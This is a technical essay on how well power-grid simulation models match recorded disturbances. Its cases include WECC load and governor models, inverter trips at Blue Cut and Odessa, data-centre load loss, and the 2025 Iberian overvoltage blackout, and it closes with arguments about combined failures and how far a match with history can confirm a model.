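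The task force got most of its data without fitting models to grid disturbances. Bonneville and the utility Southern California Edison connected air conditioners, refrigerators, fans and pumps to a programmable power supply and recorded how each responded to voltage dips. Building surveys helped show what share of the load each kind of equipment made up. Engineers then prepared data for twelve climate zones, four kinds of substation and every hour of the day in different seasons.

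Bonneville found that the new model improved the simulated damping of the August 2000 oscillation, and Southern California Edison used it to match several recordings of delayed voltage recovery. However, WECC concluded from further validation studies that the air-conditioner model predicted worse outcomes than actually occurred. It described well how stalled air conditioners affect the grid, but it could not reliably predict whether they would stall, or how many would.

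Later laboratory tests revealed part of the reason. The first tests had suggested that a compressor stalls if the voltage stays below 60 percent for two cycles, or a thirtieth of a second. The new tests showed that stalling also depends on when in the cycle the fault occurs. If the voltage drops as the alternating wave passes through zero, a strong braking force stalls the compressor very quickly, whereas the compressor is more likely to keep running if the drop comes at the wave's peak.

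Compressors are also more likely to keep running if the voltage falls over one cycle than if it falls instantly. Recordings of real faults show this slower fall, because motors briefly feed power back into the grid. Testing a component separately therefore doesn't guarantee a correct parameter, since the test may be harsher than actual operating conditions.

WECC responded by introducing the composite model in phases. In the first phase, engineers assumed that no air conditioner stalls during a fault. All of WECC's planning and operating cases included the model from 2014, but in 2015 the second phase, which included stalling, was still on hold pending better validation. Utilities were therefore setting operating limits with the model's ability to represent delayed voltage recovery switched off.

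The model also had problems with load tripping. In July 2009 a fault in Utah caused nearly 900 megawatts of voltage-sensitive load to trip, and WECC's 2011 and 2012 studies found errors in the model's motor protection settings. The model had more than 120 parameters but used one set for all loads in the same climate zone, so it could not represent differences between neighbouring substations of the same kind.

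### A more successful correction: the thermal governors

Switching off the steam turbines' governors led to better results, but again only after more work. By the early 2000s WECC had recordings of many generation losses, and the simulated frequency still fell less than the real one, while the simulated flow on the California–Oregon Intertie rose too little. Pereira, Undrill and colleagues (2003), in *A new thermal governor modeling approach in the WECC*, found that only about 40 percent of the simulated governor response actually occurred.

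In the imaginary grid from the previous section, if governors gave only 40 percent of their assumed response, the loss of 1 gigawatt would lower the frequency by 0.22 hertz instead of 0.10.

WECC needed to know which plants responded, because the flow on a long line depends on where the extra power comes from. An engineer could have corrected the frequency curve by multiplying every governor's response by 0.4, but that could have left the simulated flows wrong.

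A test in May 2001 covered the whole western grid. Operators turned off automatic generation control everywhere, so that only the governors would respond, and disconnected generation at the Grand Coulee and Hoover dams. The recordings showed that much of the thermal generation in the south did not respond to low frequency. At many other plants, a load controller let the turbine raise its output at first, then quickly brought it back to the scheduled value.

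Engineers then used past recordings to sort the generating units into three groups: those that respond, those that respond and then withdraw, and those that don't respond. The new model represents each group. Pereira and colleagues built its database from disturbance monitoring and staged tests. A follow-on paper, *New thermal governor model selection and validation in the WECC* (Pereira, Kosterev and colleagues, 2004), describes how to obtain validated data for the governor models.

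WECC checked the model on several large generation losses in 2002, comparing the frequency, the flows on major lines and the damping of swings. Pereira (2005), in *New thermal governor model development*, reports checks on many large disturbances and says that WECC had adopted the model for all its planning and operating studies.

This is much better evidence than the interim load model had. The recordings showed what individual plants did, so engineers did not have to infer each governor's setting from one frequency curve for the whole grid. The checks also covered flows and damping, which a model could get wrong while matching the frequency. But NERC gives no error figures for the 2002 checks, and all of the checks concerned one kind of event, the sudden loss of generation.

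In a more unusual disturbance on 14 June 2004, several relays failed, a fault lasted more than 30 seconds, and three units of the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona tripped. The simulation did reasonably well at reproducing the frequency and the flows on major lines, which the governor work had aimed to correct. But at low voltage the simulated Palo Verde generators supplied nearly 50 percent more reactive power than the real ones.

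Bonneville independently found an error in the same direction at almost all the large hydropower plants it examined. NERC attributes the error to how simulation programs treated magnetic saturation, the limit on how much a machine's iron can strengthen its magnetic field. An accurate governor model could not reveal or correct this error, because governors control active power.

### Plant models that failed after testing

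Errors in the models of individual plants also remained after the tests that were meant to remove them. After the 1996 blackouts, WSCC required owners to test every generator larger than 10 megawatts. Engineers who visited the plants found modern exciters represented by models of an older type, and stabilisers that were active in the model but out of service at the plant. The visits improved many models, especially those of exciters.

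According to *A Generic and Robust Model Validation & Calibration Software*, a set of slides by Wang, Menon and colleagues, 60 to 70 percent of plant models in Bonneville's experience failed to match recordings even though they had already been through this baseline test. The slides don't include the number of plants Bonneville examined or how close a curve had to be to count as a match. Silverstein and colleagues gave the same range, and two of them were Bonneville engineers, so the figure probably comes from the agency itself. It is best read as an estimate by experienced engineers of how often they saw a mismatch.

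One cause is that a correct test result may never reach the model. At the Klamath Falls plant in Oregon, the baseline test report gave a value of zero for a setting that adjusts the voltage control, but WECC's database contained 0.15. Engineers noticed the error when they studied the Arizona generation loss of July 2012. The error was still there when they studied another event the following year.

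A plant model calibrated to one disturbance doesn't reliably predict others either. Wang, Menon and colleagues fitted a generator's parameters to single events from a 2016 NERC and NASPI workshop, then simulated the other events in the collection. The fitted parameters did not explain those events well.

Wang and colleagues fitted twelve events at a gas-fired plant in sequence, carrying information from each fit into the next. In the version with the closest fits, the error in reactive power fell in all twelve events. The error in active power fell in ten and rose in the other two, from 3.10 to 3.72 and from 14.68 to 19.25 in the slides' units. The parameter values labeled as true in the slides give even larger errors in those two events (4.15 and 20.49), so wrong parameters probably didn't cause the increases. The fitting used all twelve events, so these results don't show how well the model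 would predict a new one.

### The western model in 2013 and 2014

On 30 May 2013, fires in Southern California caused repeated faults on the Pacific HVDC Intertie. To keep the rest of the grid stable, an automatic protection scheme disconnected generators in the Northwest, for a net loss of 2,895 megawatts. WECC's *Model Validation and System Performance Analysis for PDCI RAS Event* (2014) describes engineers' attempt to reproduce the event.

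In the first simulations, several plants became unstable, although the real plants had not. The cause was the same voltage-control setting as at Klamath Falls. Two widely used simulation programs use opposite signs for this setting, and the error at one plant very likely arose when someone converted the data from one program to the other.

With these errors corrected, the model reproduced the initial fall in frequency and the initial rise in flows on the major lines. After that, the simulated frequency recovered too far and the flows rose too little. WECC had seen similar errors in the flows before it introduced the new governor model. Marking more plants as unresponsive or load-controlled made little difference, so the remaining error probably had other sources as well.

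The model also closely matched the strongest oscillation, which had a frequency of 0.39 hertz and damping of 12.2 percent in the recording, and 0.41 hertz and 12.8 percent in the simulation. A slower north–south oscillation, at 0.24 hertz, had damping of 10.4 percent in the recording but 29 percent in the simulation. Its frequency is close to that of the swings that split the grid in 1996. WECC cautions that the slower oscillation was too weak in this event for an accurate estimate, so the comparison cannot establish whether the simulated damping is seriously wrong.

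A year later, on 16 May 2014, a line in Oregon tripped while the one beside it was out of service. The protection scheme disconnected 2,563 megawatts of generation, and the frequency fell to 59.72 hertz. The simulated frequency matched the recording "quite well", according to WECC's *Model Validation Report for May 16, 2014 RAS Event* (2014), but the flows on major lines and the responses of individual generators matched less closely. WECC had not systematically reviewed the frequency response of its power plants since 2003, so most of its records of which plants respond were more than ten years old.

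The good match in frequency also depended on information nobody would have had in advance. About two seconds after the line tripped, a separate protection scheme disconnected a generator at the Kemano hydropower plant in British Columbia. The model did not include that scheme. About 40 seconds into the event, a 445-megawatt coal unit at Springerville in Arizona tripped because of high furnace pressure, which grid models normally leave out. The engineers entered both trips by hand at the recorded times.

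The re-simulation of August 1996 likewise started from a known list of failures. Such studies test whether a model gives the right voltages and frequency once engineers have specified which equipment trips and when. They don't test whether the model could have predicted the trips, even though each trip can cause the next in a blackout.

The 2014 study also revealed that WECC's model lacked a control link that helps neighbouring generators at the John Day and The Dalles dams share reactive power stably. The omission is harmless in planning studies, because engineers usually give neighbouring generators identical outputs. But on 16 May their outputs differed, and the simulated generators became unstable. WECC got around the problem at John Day by giving each generator the average output. The same problem had already appeared in the 2012 and 2013 studies.

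Several hundred megawatts of wind generation also had no dynamic model, so the engineers subtracted it from the load. Other wind models were unstable, and the engineers replaced them with data from the 2013 study.

### Rooftop solar and load in three Australian incidents

A more recent comparison comes from Australia, where the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the main grids, had developed dynamic models of rooftop solar and of consumers' load by 2024. AEMO's *Validation of dynamic models for distributed PV and composite load* (2025) compares these models with recordings of three incidents that occurred within six weeks: a fault sequence in Victoria and two faults near Adelaide, South Australia. In each incident, the voltage dip caused some solar systems and some consumers' equipment to disconnect.

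The table gives AEMO's best estimates of the losses in megawatts, with their ranges in brackets, and the simulated values.

| Incident (2024) | Solar lost, estimated | Solar lost, simulated | Load lost, estimated | Load lost, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victoria, 13 February | 424 (347–508) | 419 | 1,294 (1,111–1,577) | 909 |
| South Australia, 25 March | 222 (192–266) | 223 | 104 (59–158) | 200 |
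| South Australia, 27 March | 143 (117–156) | 175 | 75 (36–95) | 165 |

The solar settings carried over well from one state to the other. Two of the three simulated losses were almost exact, and the third was 19 megawatts above the estimated range. This is probably because the fleets were similar and AEMO knew what they contained. A solar inverter's response to a voltage dip depends largely on the technical standard in force when it was installed, and Australia records installation dates. About two-thirds of the capacity in each state was installed under the same standard, and only 11 or 12 percent under the newest one.

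The load settings did not carry over. The simulation lost too little load in Victoria and about twice as much as it should have in South Australia. The estimated loss was about 13 percent of total demand in Victoria, then 6 and 4 percent in South Australia. The simulated loss was between 9 and 11 percent each time, even though the estimated losses differed by a factor of three.

In a rough calculation, the load model can be tuned to match the 25 March incident exactly by multiplying its simulated load loss by 0.52. The same factor would have given 86 megawatts for 27 March, well inside the estimated range. This would have been a weak test on a held-out event, because the two faults happened two days apart at neighbouring power stations. For Victoria, the factor would have given 473 megawatts, little more than a third of the actual loss.

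Part of the Victorian error comes from the model's structure. Six transmission towers failed in a storm, and four faults followed within about five seconds. At a substation in Melbourne, more load disconnected after each fault. The models can represent disconnections from only the first fault in a series, so AEMO simulated the deepest fault alone for the statewide comparison. Some of the missing 385 megawatts may have disconnected during the other three faults. But the model also lost too little load at the Melbourne substation when AEMO played back the voltage from the last two faults, so the omitted faults may not explain the whole error.

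This test was also not fully independent. AEMO adjusted the simulated faults in Victoria and on 25 March to match measured voltages, and it writes that it tuned the model to the change in demand about a minute after the fault on 25 March. Even so, net demand on the grid that day rose by only 23 megawatts in the simulation, compared with 118 in reality.

AEMO recommends allowing for an uncertainty of 30 percent of the size of the event when using the models. As a share of the load loss alone, the two South Australian errors were far larger, at roughly 90 and 120 percent. The new models were still clearly better than AEMO's older load model in almost every comparison, because the older model shows no disconnections.

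The older model got one result right by accident. At Ringwood, a suburban substation in Melbourne, consumers' load and solar generation fell by similar amounts, so net demand barely changed. The older model also showed almost no change because it left out both effects. When AEMO combined the old load model with the new solar model, the simulation became less accurate because only one of the two errors remained.

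The new models also reproduced the first fraction of a second after a fault well. On suburban lines in Adelaide with a lot of rooftop solar, consumers' equipment recovers slightly faster than the solar systems, so net demand briefly jumps. On 25 March, a line at North Unley was drawing 0.78 megawatts before the fault, and its net demand then rose by 4.5 megawatts. The models reproduced this jump on both March dates.

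AEMO then used the models to simulate a more severe fault with more solar generation. In the most extreme case, South Australia's simulated demand jumped by more than 1,000 megawatts for up to a fifth of a second, which is comparable to losing a large power station. The matches on the suburban lines make such a jump plausible, but nobody has measured one across the whole state, because no instruments record the state's total demand fast enough.

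## Why do new equipment, new operating conditions and compound events escape the record?

Grid operators need to predict many events for which they have no recording, such as AEMO's simulated jump in demand. The next disturbance may involve control software that has never been exposed to such a fault, a generation pattern in which a different mechanism dominates, or several failures at once.

### A misread frequency in California

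A conventional generator's first response to a fault comes from the mass of its rotor and from its magnetic fields, and almost any disturbance reveals something about them. A solar inverter, which has no rotor, responds through software that measures the grid's voltage, sets how much current to inject and stops the inverter if a reading leaves its permitted range. The code that stops the inverter runs only in abnormal conditions, so years of ordinary operation may give no information about it.

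On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in Southern California reached a corridor of five high-voltage lines. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) counts fifteen faults that day, all of similar size and duration. Circuit breakers cleared them all normally. Eleven caused no recorded loss of solar power, three led to losses of 30 to 311 megawatts, and one, at 11:45, led to a loss of 1,178 megawatts. In that last case, the plants' inverters stopped because of their own settings, not because the fault had cut any of the plants off from the grid.

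About 700 megawatts stopped because the inverters measured a frequency below 57 hertz. The grid's actual frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz. An inverter finds the frequency with a phase-locked loop (PLL), a control that follows the angle of the voltage wave and calculates how fast it advances. A short circuit between two phases makes that angle jump. In a simplified calculation, a jump of $\Delta\theta$ degrees measured over a time $T$ looks like a frequency change of

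$$\Delta f = \frac{\Delta\theta}{360^\circ \cdot T}.$$

A backward phase jump of 18 degrees over one cycle, a sixtieth of a second, looks like a frequency drop from 60 to 57 hertz. The inverters' settings made them trip within 10 milliseconds of such a reading and stay off for about five minutes.

Those settings came from manufacturers misunderstanding a table in a NERC standard. For the western grid, the table listed "instantaneous trip" at frequencies of 57 hertz and below, which manufacturers read as an instruction to trip. NERC's report recommended clarifying that plants *may* trip at those frequencies if their equipment needs protection. A model based on the standard's intended meaning would have got the plants' behaviour wrong.

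About 450 megawatts more was lost to momentary cessation, in which an inverter stays connected but injects no current while the voltage is below 90 or above 110 percent of normal. These inverters took about two minutes to return to full output. Overcurrent protection on the direct-current side of the inverters tripped roughly another 100 megawatts, and the manufacturers could not yet explain these trips when NERC published its report.

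Similar losses may have gone unnoticed before. The utility's telemetry took one sample about every four seconds, so a plant that stopped and recovered within a second could go unrecorded. Once Southern California Edison and the state's grid operator knew what to look for, they found more cases. By May 2017 they had listed eleven, including the four on the day of the fire.

NERC's task force then studied the risk with a generic solar model in phasor simulations. The model had a voltage threshold for momentary cessation and a recovery rate, but it could not represent the frequency error, which had caused more than half of the loss. The task force left that error out and assumed that new inverter settings would fix it.

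When the task force simulated the 11:45 fault, about 4,013 megawatts of solar generation briefly stopped, compared with the 450 megawatts attributed to momentary cessation in the real event. The gap is not a prediction error, because the simulation used the solar output of a record day in March 2017 and the engineers deliberately gave every inverter the sensitive 90 percent threshold. The amount of generation affected depends heavily on that threshold. For a more severe fault, it fell from 7,198 megawatts at 90 percent to 5,421 megawatts at 75 percent. In a parallel study by Southern California Edison, a 50 percent threshold left very few inverters affected.

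The two studies also disagreed about the worst case, in which every inverter below 90 percent voltage trips and stays off. The frequency fell to 59.37 hertz in WECC's simulation, low enough to start disconnecting consumers automatically, but only to 59.62 hertz in Edison's, which was too high to trigger this. The studies had different plants running and modelled the load differently, and no recorded event could have shown which result was closer to reality.

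### Two events at Odessa, Texas

After Blue Cut, the manufacturer of the affected inverters agreed to make them wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency. This fixed the known error, since a fault's distortion lasts only a few hundredths of a second. But NERC investigated four more losses of solar generation in California between 2017 and 2020, and then similar losses occurred in Texas.

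On 9 May 2021, a surge arrester failed at a gas-fired power station near Odessa. The breaker cleared the fault within three cycles. According to NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), the power station lost 192 megawatts of output, wind plants lost 36 and solar plants lost 1,112. The affected solar plants were up to 200 miles away.

The causes included PLLs that lost track of the voltage wave, overvoltage trips, momentary cessation, and unwanted interactions between inverters and plant controllers. NERC and Texas RE, the regional reliability body, also found protections inside inverters that respond to the voltage at the inverter's terminals, regardless of the voltage at the plant's connection point. Some of these protections are hard-coded in the inverter. Owners had submitted documents showing that their plants' settings complied with the standard, and auditors checked those documents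 rather than how the plants performed during faults.

NERC and Texas RE concluded that ordinary phasor simulations don't contain enough detail to show these trips, and that EMT studies before connection should have revealed all of them. The second conclusion is somewhat optimistic, because an EMT model can show a trip only if the manufacturer has included that protection and someone has entered the settings used at the site. Few developers or grid companies were doing such studies.

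Another fault near Odessa in June 2022 provided a rare second large test of many of the same plants. Hariharan (2022), presenting an analysis by the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, put the solar loss at 1,709 megawatts across fourteen sites. Nine of those sites had also lost output in 2021. Inverters from one manufacturer accounted for 62 percent of the solar loss in 2021 and 65 percent in 2022.

At that level the events look like repeats, but the causes at individual plants could be different, as ERCOT (2022) found:

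| Plant | Loss in 2021 | Cause in 2021 | Loss in 2022 | Cause in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 150 MW | PLL lost synchronism | 133 MW | Jump in voltage phase |
| P | Not applicable | Not applicable | 176 MW | AC overcurrent |
| T | Not applicable | Not applicable | 259 MW | AC overcurrent |

Plant B's engineers repaired the 2021 fault by disabling the function that had tripped the plant. A year later, a different function tripped it, and the plant lost almost as much power as before.

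An inverter with several protective functions trips when the fastest of them acts. If function $i$ would act after a time $t_i$, a recording shows only

$$t_{\text{trip}} = \min(t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_n).$$

The recording shows only that the other functions would not have acted sooner than the one that tripped the plant. When engineers disable that fastest function, the plant's response depends on the next one, and the recording contains almost nothing about it. If a model of plant B had been calibrated to the 2021 event and then updated to remove the disabled function, it would have shown the plant staying connected in 2022, unless it also included the phase-jump protection with the right setting.

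After the second event, the engineers at plant B disabled the phase-jump function too, raised the voltage thresholds and made the inverters' voltage control less aggressive. These changes may well have solved the problem, but the plant now runs in a third configuration that neither recording tests directly.

Shattuck, a NERC engineer, writes in *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?* that none of the phasor or EMT models of the plants affected in the 2022 event could recreate their behaviour. According to NERC's own report on the event, however, nobody had tested the EMT models. The evidence therefore shows that the phasor models failed but leaves open how well the EMT models would have done.

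NERC (2023) investigated a similar loss in southwest Utah in April 2023, and WECC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* covers four more in 2024. In the largest of these, on 25 March, a fault at a 500-kilovolt substation caused 28 solar and wind units to lose 1,046 megawatts. In another, battery plants also lost output. Engineers now know about many of the trip functions involved and can add them to their models. But each new product or software update can change how plants behave, and a plant's record under its old software is then weaker evidence.

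### Data centres that count voltage dips

Large data centres have created a similar problem on the demand side. On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load in Virginia disconnected from the grid almost simultaneously. NERC's review traced the incident to a faulty surge arrester on a 230-kilovolt line. Automatic equipment re-energised the line several times, and the fault returned each time, so the voltage at the data centres dipped six times in 82 seconds.

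Data centres have backup power supplies that take over when the grid voltage dips. NERC learned that some of these supplies count the dips and, after three within a minute, keep the data centre on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The switch to backup power reduced demand on the grid while generation stayed the same, so frequency and voltage rose.

Engineers cannot detect a counter of this kind from a recording of one dip. They could calibrate a model that reproduces hundreds of well-separated dips and still predict that the data centres would return after the sixth dip. The model would need an extra state that counts recent dips. AEMO's load model had a related gap in Victoria, where it could represent disconnections from only the first fault in a series.

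The loss of about 3,800 megawatts in PJM's Dominion zone in July 2026 was roughly two and a half times as large. Operators have few large events like these for testing models such as PERC1, and new data centres may have different backup systems.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 megawatts of load and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 megawatts and took 12 hours. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a report by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, attributes the collapse to many interacting factors and calls it the first of its kind in Europe. Rising voltage disconnected generators one after another, whereas operators usually worry about a power shortage or falling voltage.

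Most of the equipment was familiar on the day of the Iberian blackout, and so was the weather. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel regarded it as a typical spring day in southwest Spain, with renewable output following its usual pattern. Wind and solar supplied about 70 percent of Spain's generation, according to Bialek (2026), and Spain was exporting power to its neighbours. Only ten conventional plants were providing dynamic voltage control, which adjusts a plant's reactive power as the voltage changes. These plants were mainly in the centre and north, while much of the wind and solar generation was in the southwest.

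The location matters because voltage depends on the local balance of reactive power. Too little of it lowers the voltage, and too much raises it. A high-voltage line both produces and consumes reactive power, and its net production is roughly

$$Q_{\text{line}} = BV^2 - XI^2,$$

where $V$ is the voltage, $I$ the current, and $B$ and $X$ are fixed properties of the line. When the current falls, the line consumes less and the voltage rises. The first term then grows too, because it depends on the square of the voltage.

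Most Spanish wind and solar plants could not counteract this because they ran at a fixed power factor, which kept their reactive power in a constant ratio to their active power. A plant that absorbs 0.2 megavars for every megawatt it generates will absorb 20 megavars at 100 megawatts and 10 at 50, whatever the voltage. If it suddenly reduces its output, it also absorbs less reactive power, which pushes the voltage up.

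At 12:03 power swings appeared on the grid, and the Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure to calm them. The procedure worked, but it also lowered the flows on Spanish lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. The voltage was low at times during the swings, so operators had switched off some shunt reactors, the coils that absorb reactive power. Staff had to switch them back on by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected.

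The rest took less than half a minute. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation of the findings, gives this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar trips in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar trips in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar trips in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency is falling; Iberia loses synchronism with the rest of Europe |
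| 12:33:21 | All AC lines to France and Morocco have disconnected |

### How one trip led to the next

When a plant tripped, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose and other plants reached their overvoltage limits and tripped too. Small rooftop systems also disconnected. This changed the flows between the transmission and local grids, left some transmission lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage further.

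A small invented example shows when such a cascade stops. Suppose the loss of 100 megawatts raises the voltage in a region by 1 kilovolt, and each extra kilovolt trips another 50 megawatts. An initial loss of 300 megawatts raises the voltage by 3 kilovolts and trips 150 more, which trips 75 more, and so on. If $g$ is the size of each round relative to the one before, the total loss is

$$P_{\text{total}} = P_0(1 + g + g^2 + \cdots) = \frac{P_0}{1-g}, \qquad g < 1.$$

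Here $g$ is 0.5, so the cascade stops at 600 megawatts. If each kilovolt trips 120 megawatts instead, $g$ is 1.2, so every round is larger than the last. The cascade then continues until something else changes, such as the region running out of plants to trip.

Both factors in $g$ are hard to learn from ordinary days. The rise in voltage per lost megawatt depends on how many nearby plants are actively controlling the voltage, and few were on 28 April. The megawatts that trip per kilovolt depend on how the plants' trip settings are distributed. Nothing trips while the voltage stays below the lowest setting, so recordings from a thousand such days would be consistent with both $g = 0.5$ and $g = 1.2$.

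Spain also left little room between normal operation and the trip settings. Its upper voltage limit on the 400-kilovolt grid was 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal. A plant set to trip at 110 percent of 400 kilovolts, or 440, would have a margin of 5 kilovolts in Spain and 20 in Portugal.

A model based on the official rules would probably have overestimated the margin. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Enlit World's summary of the final report mentions thresholds measured away from the plants' connection points, and instantaneous trips. Many renewable plants also connected through third-party substations. According to EPRI, an American power industry research institute, rapid changes on the 400-kilovolt side of these substations caused overvoltages on the 220-kilovolt side. A simulation could have shown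 the 400-kilovolt grid within its limits and still missed the resulting trips.

Conventional generators were also supposed to make their reactive power follow a reference at least 75 percent of the time, but ENTSO-E found that some did not comply. The rule did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and they faced no economic consequences for failing to follow the reference.

### Why the usual defences didn't work

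Spain and Portugal both activated their system defence plans, which disconnect pumps and then consumers when the frequency falls. This is the right response to a shortage of generation, but it can worsen an overvoltage cascade because disconnected consumers stop absorbing reactive power and the lines carry less current. ENTSO-E concluded that the plans could not stop the blackout because it was an overvoltage event, and recommends updating them to deal with fast voltage changes.

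More inertia would not have addressed the cause either, because heavier rotors slow a fall in frequency but do not absorb surplus reactive power. The three large trips in the timeline came before the frequency fell and Iberia lost synchronism, so a slower fall could only have delayed the last stage. Bialek considers the inertia that day more than adequate and concludes that it played no role in the blackout. A few more conventional generators in the southwest might still have helped, because they can control voltage as well as provide inertia.

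More power lines to France are another common proposal. Damian Cortinas, who chaired ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters that doubling the interconnection capacity would not have prevented the blackout (*Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*, The Sun Malaysia).

A model calibrated to frequency events could have reproduced every earlier loss of a large power station and given operators little information about the 28 April disturbance. That disturbance depended far more on trip thresholds, reactive power settings and the time people needed to switch reactors than on inertia or governors.

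### Was the blackout foreseeable?

There is a good argument that engineers could have foreseen the blackout, even though ENTSO-E calls it unprecedented. EPRI notes that overvoltages and disconnections had been a persistent problem before 28 April. Regulations required renewable plants to operate at a fixed power factor, so this was already known. The shortage of voltage control was also visible in advance, because a generator meant to help control the voltage became unavailable the night before and nobody had replaced it by the next day.

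Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, cites the Spanish government's finding that only ten conventional plants were scheduled for voltage control, the fewest all year. Rouco quotes the government's analysis committee as saying that eleven thermal units were connected at 12:30, a figure not seen on any other day that year. The counts differ slightly, but by either one the grid was at the edge of its recent operating conditions, and operators could have known this before noon.

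An earlier voltage collapse, on 21 June 2024, blacked out Albania, Montenegro, Bosnia and Herzegovina and part of Croatia after high-voltage lines tripped. As in Iberia, the trouble started with a local lack of voltage control and spread within seconds or minutes. But in southeast Europe the grid was short of reactive power and the voltage fell, while Spain had too much and the voltage rose. The 2024 blackout was a reason to study voltage control more carefully, but calibrating a model to it would have provided no information about the overvoltage settings of Spanish solar plants.

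Official incident criteria can also keep warnings out of the record. An overvoltage counts as a violation only if it lasts longer than 30 seconds, according to the classification chapter of the final report, reproduced in the blog post *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). In Spain the voltage was above 110 percent of normal for 16 seconds before it collapsed, so Europe's first overvoltage blackout includes no official overvoltage violation in Spain or Portugal. The swings beforehand met none of the criteria either. An engineer who searched only a database of classified incidents would miss short overvoltages like these, even if they had happened many times.

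The risk was foreseeable, but the exact cascade was much less so. Ordinary measurements would have shown that renewable plants did not respond to voltage and that some conventional plants responded poorly. Engineers could then have simulated the loss of a few hundred megawatts on a day with high voltage and few plants controlling it. To predict whether the cascade would stop, they would also have needed the actual trip settings, including those of small systems and privately owned substations. Normal operation does not reveal those settings, so someone would have had to collect them.

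### Why records contain so few combinations

The Iberian blackout required several conditions to occur at once, whereas grid operators normally plan for single failures. They check that the grid would survive the loss of any one component, and they keep enough reserve power for the most severe single contingency. Checking a grid with 10,000 components takes 10,000 simulations for each operating condition, which is feasible.

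The numbers grow quickly once components can fail together:

$$\binom{10{,}000}{2} = 49{,}995{,}000, \qquad \binom{10{,}000}{3} \approx 167 \text{ billion}.$$

If each simulation takes a minute, one computer needs 95 years for the pairs and more than 300,000 years for the triples. With 10,000 computers, the pairs take three and a half days and the triples about 32 years. These figures cover only one pattern of generation and demand and don't account for the order or timing of the failures. Three failures can occur in six orders, and the spacing between faults can matter too, as it did for the Virginia data centres.

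A historical record covers only a small fraction of possible double failures. Suppose a grid has 100 double failures a year for 30 years and none of them repeats. The record then contains 3,000 of the 50 million possible pairs, or 0.006 percent. It contains even less information about triple failures, which are much rarer.

Most combinations are harmless, so the problem is smaller than it appears from these numbers. Two lines at opposite ends of a continent usually have little effect on each other, so losing both is much like losing each one separately. Perhaps only a few thousand pairs are dangerous, but engineers need a model to identify them because the record contains too few pairs. If the model omits the mechanism through which two components interact, it will wrongly class their combination as harmless.

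### Why shared causes make some combinations likely

Most combinations of failures seem improbable enough to ignore if we assume that failures are independent. Suppose each line in a grid fails once every ten years on average, or with a probability of about 0.0000114 in any given hour. Two particular lines would then fail in the same hour about once every 877,000 years.

Now suppose that half of each line's failures happen in storms. Storms affect the two lines for five hours a year, and in each of those hours a line has a 1 percent chance of failing. Each line still fails once every ten years on average. But in each stormy hour, the probability that both fail is now 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. With five such hours a year, this happens about once every 2,000 years, more than 400 times as often as in the independent calculation.

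The error is much larger for three lines. If the lines failed independently, all three would be out together about once in 77 billion years. The storms cause a triple failure about once in 200,000 years, which is nearly 400,000 times as often. A grid has many groups of neighbouring lines, so such events happen somewhere on it far more often than in any one group.

The general formula for two equally exposed lines is

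$$P(\text{both fail}) = \overline{p}^{\,2} + \operatorname{Var}(p_W),$$

where $p_W$ is the probability that a line fails in weather $W$, and $\overline{p}$ is its average over all weather. The independent calculation contains only the first term. The second term measures how much the risk changes with the weather, and in the example it accounts for almost the entire result.

The formula still assumes that the lines fail independently once the weather is known. Lines may share a tower or a narrow corridor, which makes joint failures even more likely. The Blue Cut fire caused fifteen faults on one corridor in a day, and the Victorian storm of February 2024 brought down six towers. In August 1996, hot weather raised demand for air conditioning in the West while heavily loaded lines in the Northwest sagged into trees.

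Pieces of equipment can also fail from a shared cause unrelated to their location. If fourteen solar sites each had an independent 1 percent chance of losing output in a given hour, the chance of all fourteen losing it in the same hour would be $10^{-28}$. At Odessa in 2022, fourteen sites lost output after one fault, partly because many of them used inverters from the same manufacturer. A component-by-component list of contingencies would treat this as fourteen failures, but it was one fault followed by several responses that could have been predicted with information nobody had.

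Engineers can estimate the effect of storms on a pair of lines even if they have never seen the two fail together. They can sort past failures of single lines by weather, calculate how the risk changes and use the formula above. If all 10,000 components in the imaginary grid were such lines, storms would cause about 500 failures a year, which is plenty of data. Shared software produces no comparable series of small failures to learn from. Thousands of inverters with the same faulty setting may run normally for years, until a grid fault produces a reading that trips them all.

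## How much does a good match with history prove?

A match with recorded disturbances gives engineers a reason to trust a model, but a match that took months of adjustment is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made in advance. Even a long run of correct predictions puts only a loose limit on how often the model will fail, and that limit applies only to events like those already recorded.

### Confirmation and verification

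*Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) argues that nobody can verify, or prove true, a numerical model of a natural system. It deals mainly with models of groundwater and rock chemistry, including those for a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada.

If a grid model correctly predicts that the frequency will fall by 0.1 hertz after a certain loss of generation, it doesn't follow that the model is right, because a wrong model may predict the same fall. As part of their argument, Oreskes and colleagues compare this to a writer who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. A visitor who finds the writer at home cannot conclude that it is raining, since the writer may have stayed in on a sunny day.

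A wrong prediction is more conclusive than a good match, because it proves there is an error somewhere. But the error may be in the model's equations or in one of the simulation's many assumptions, such as the load before the event.

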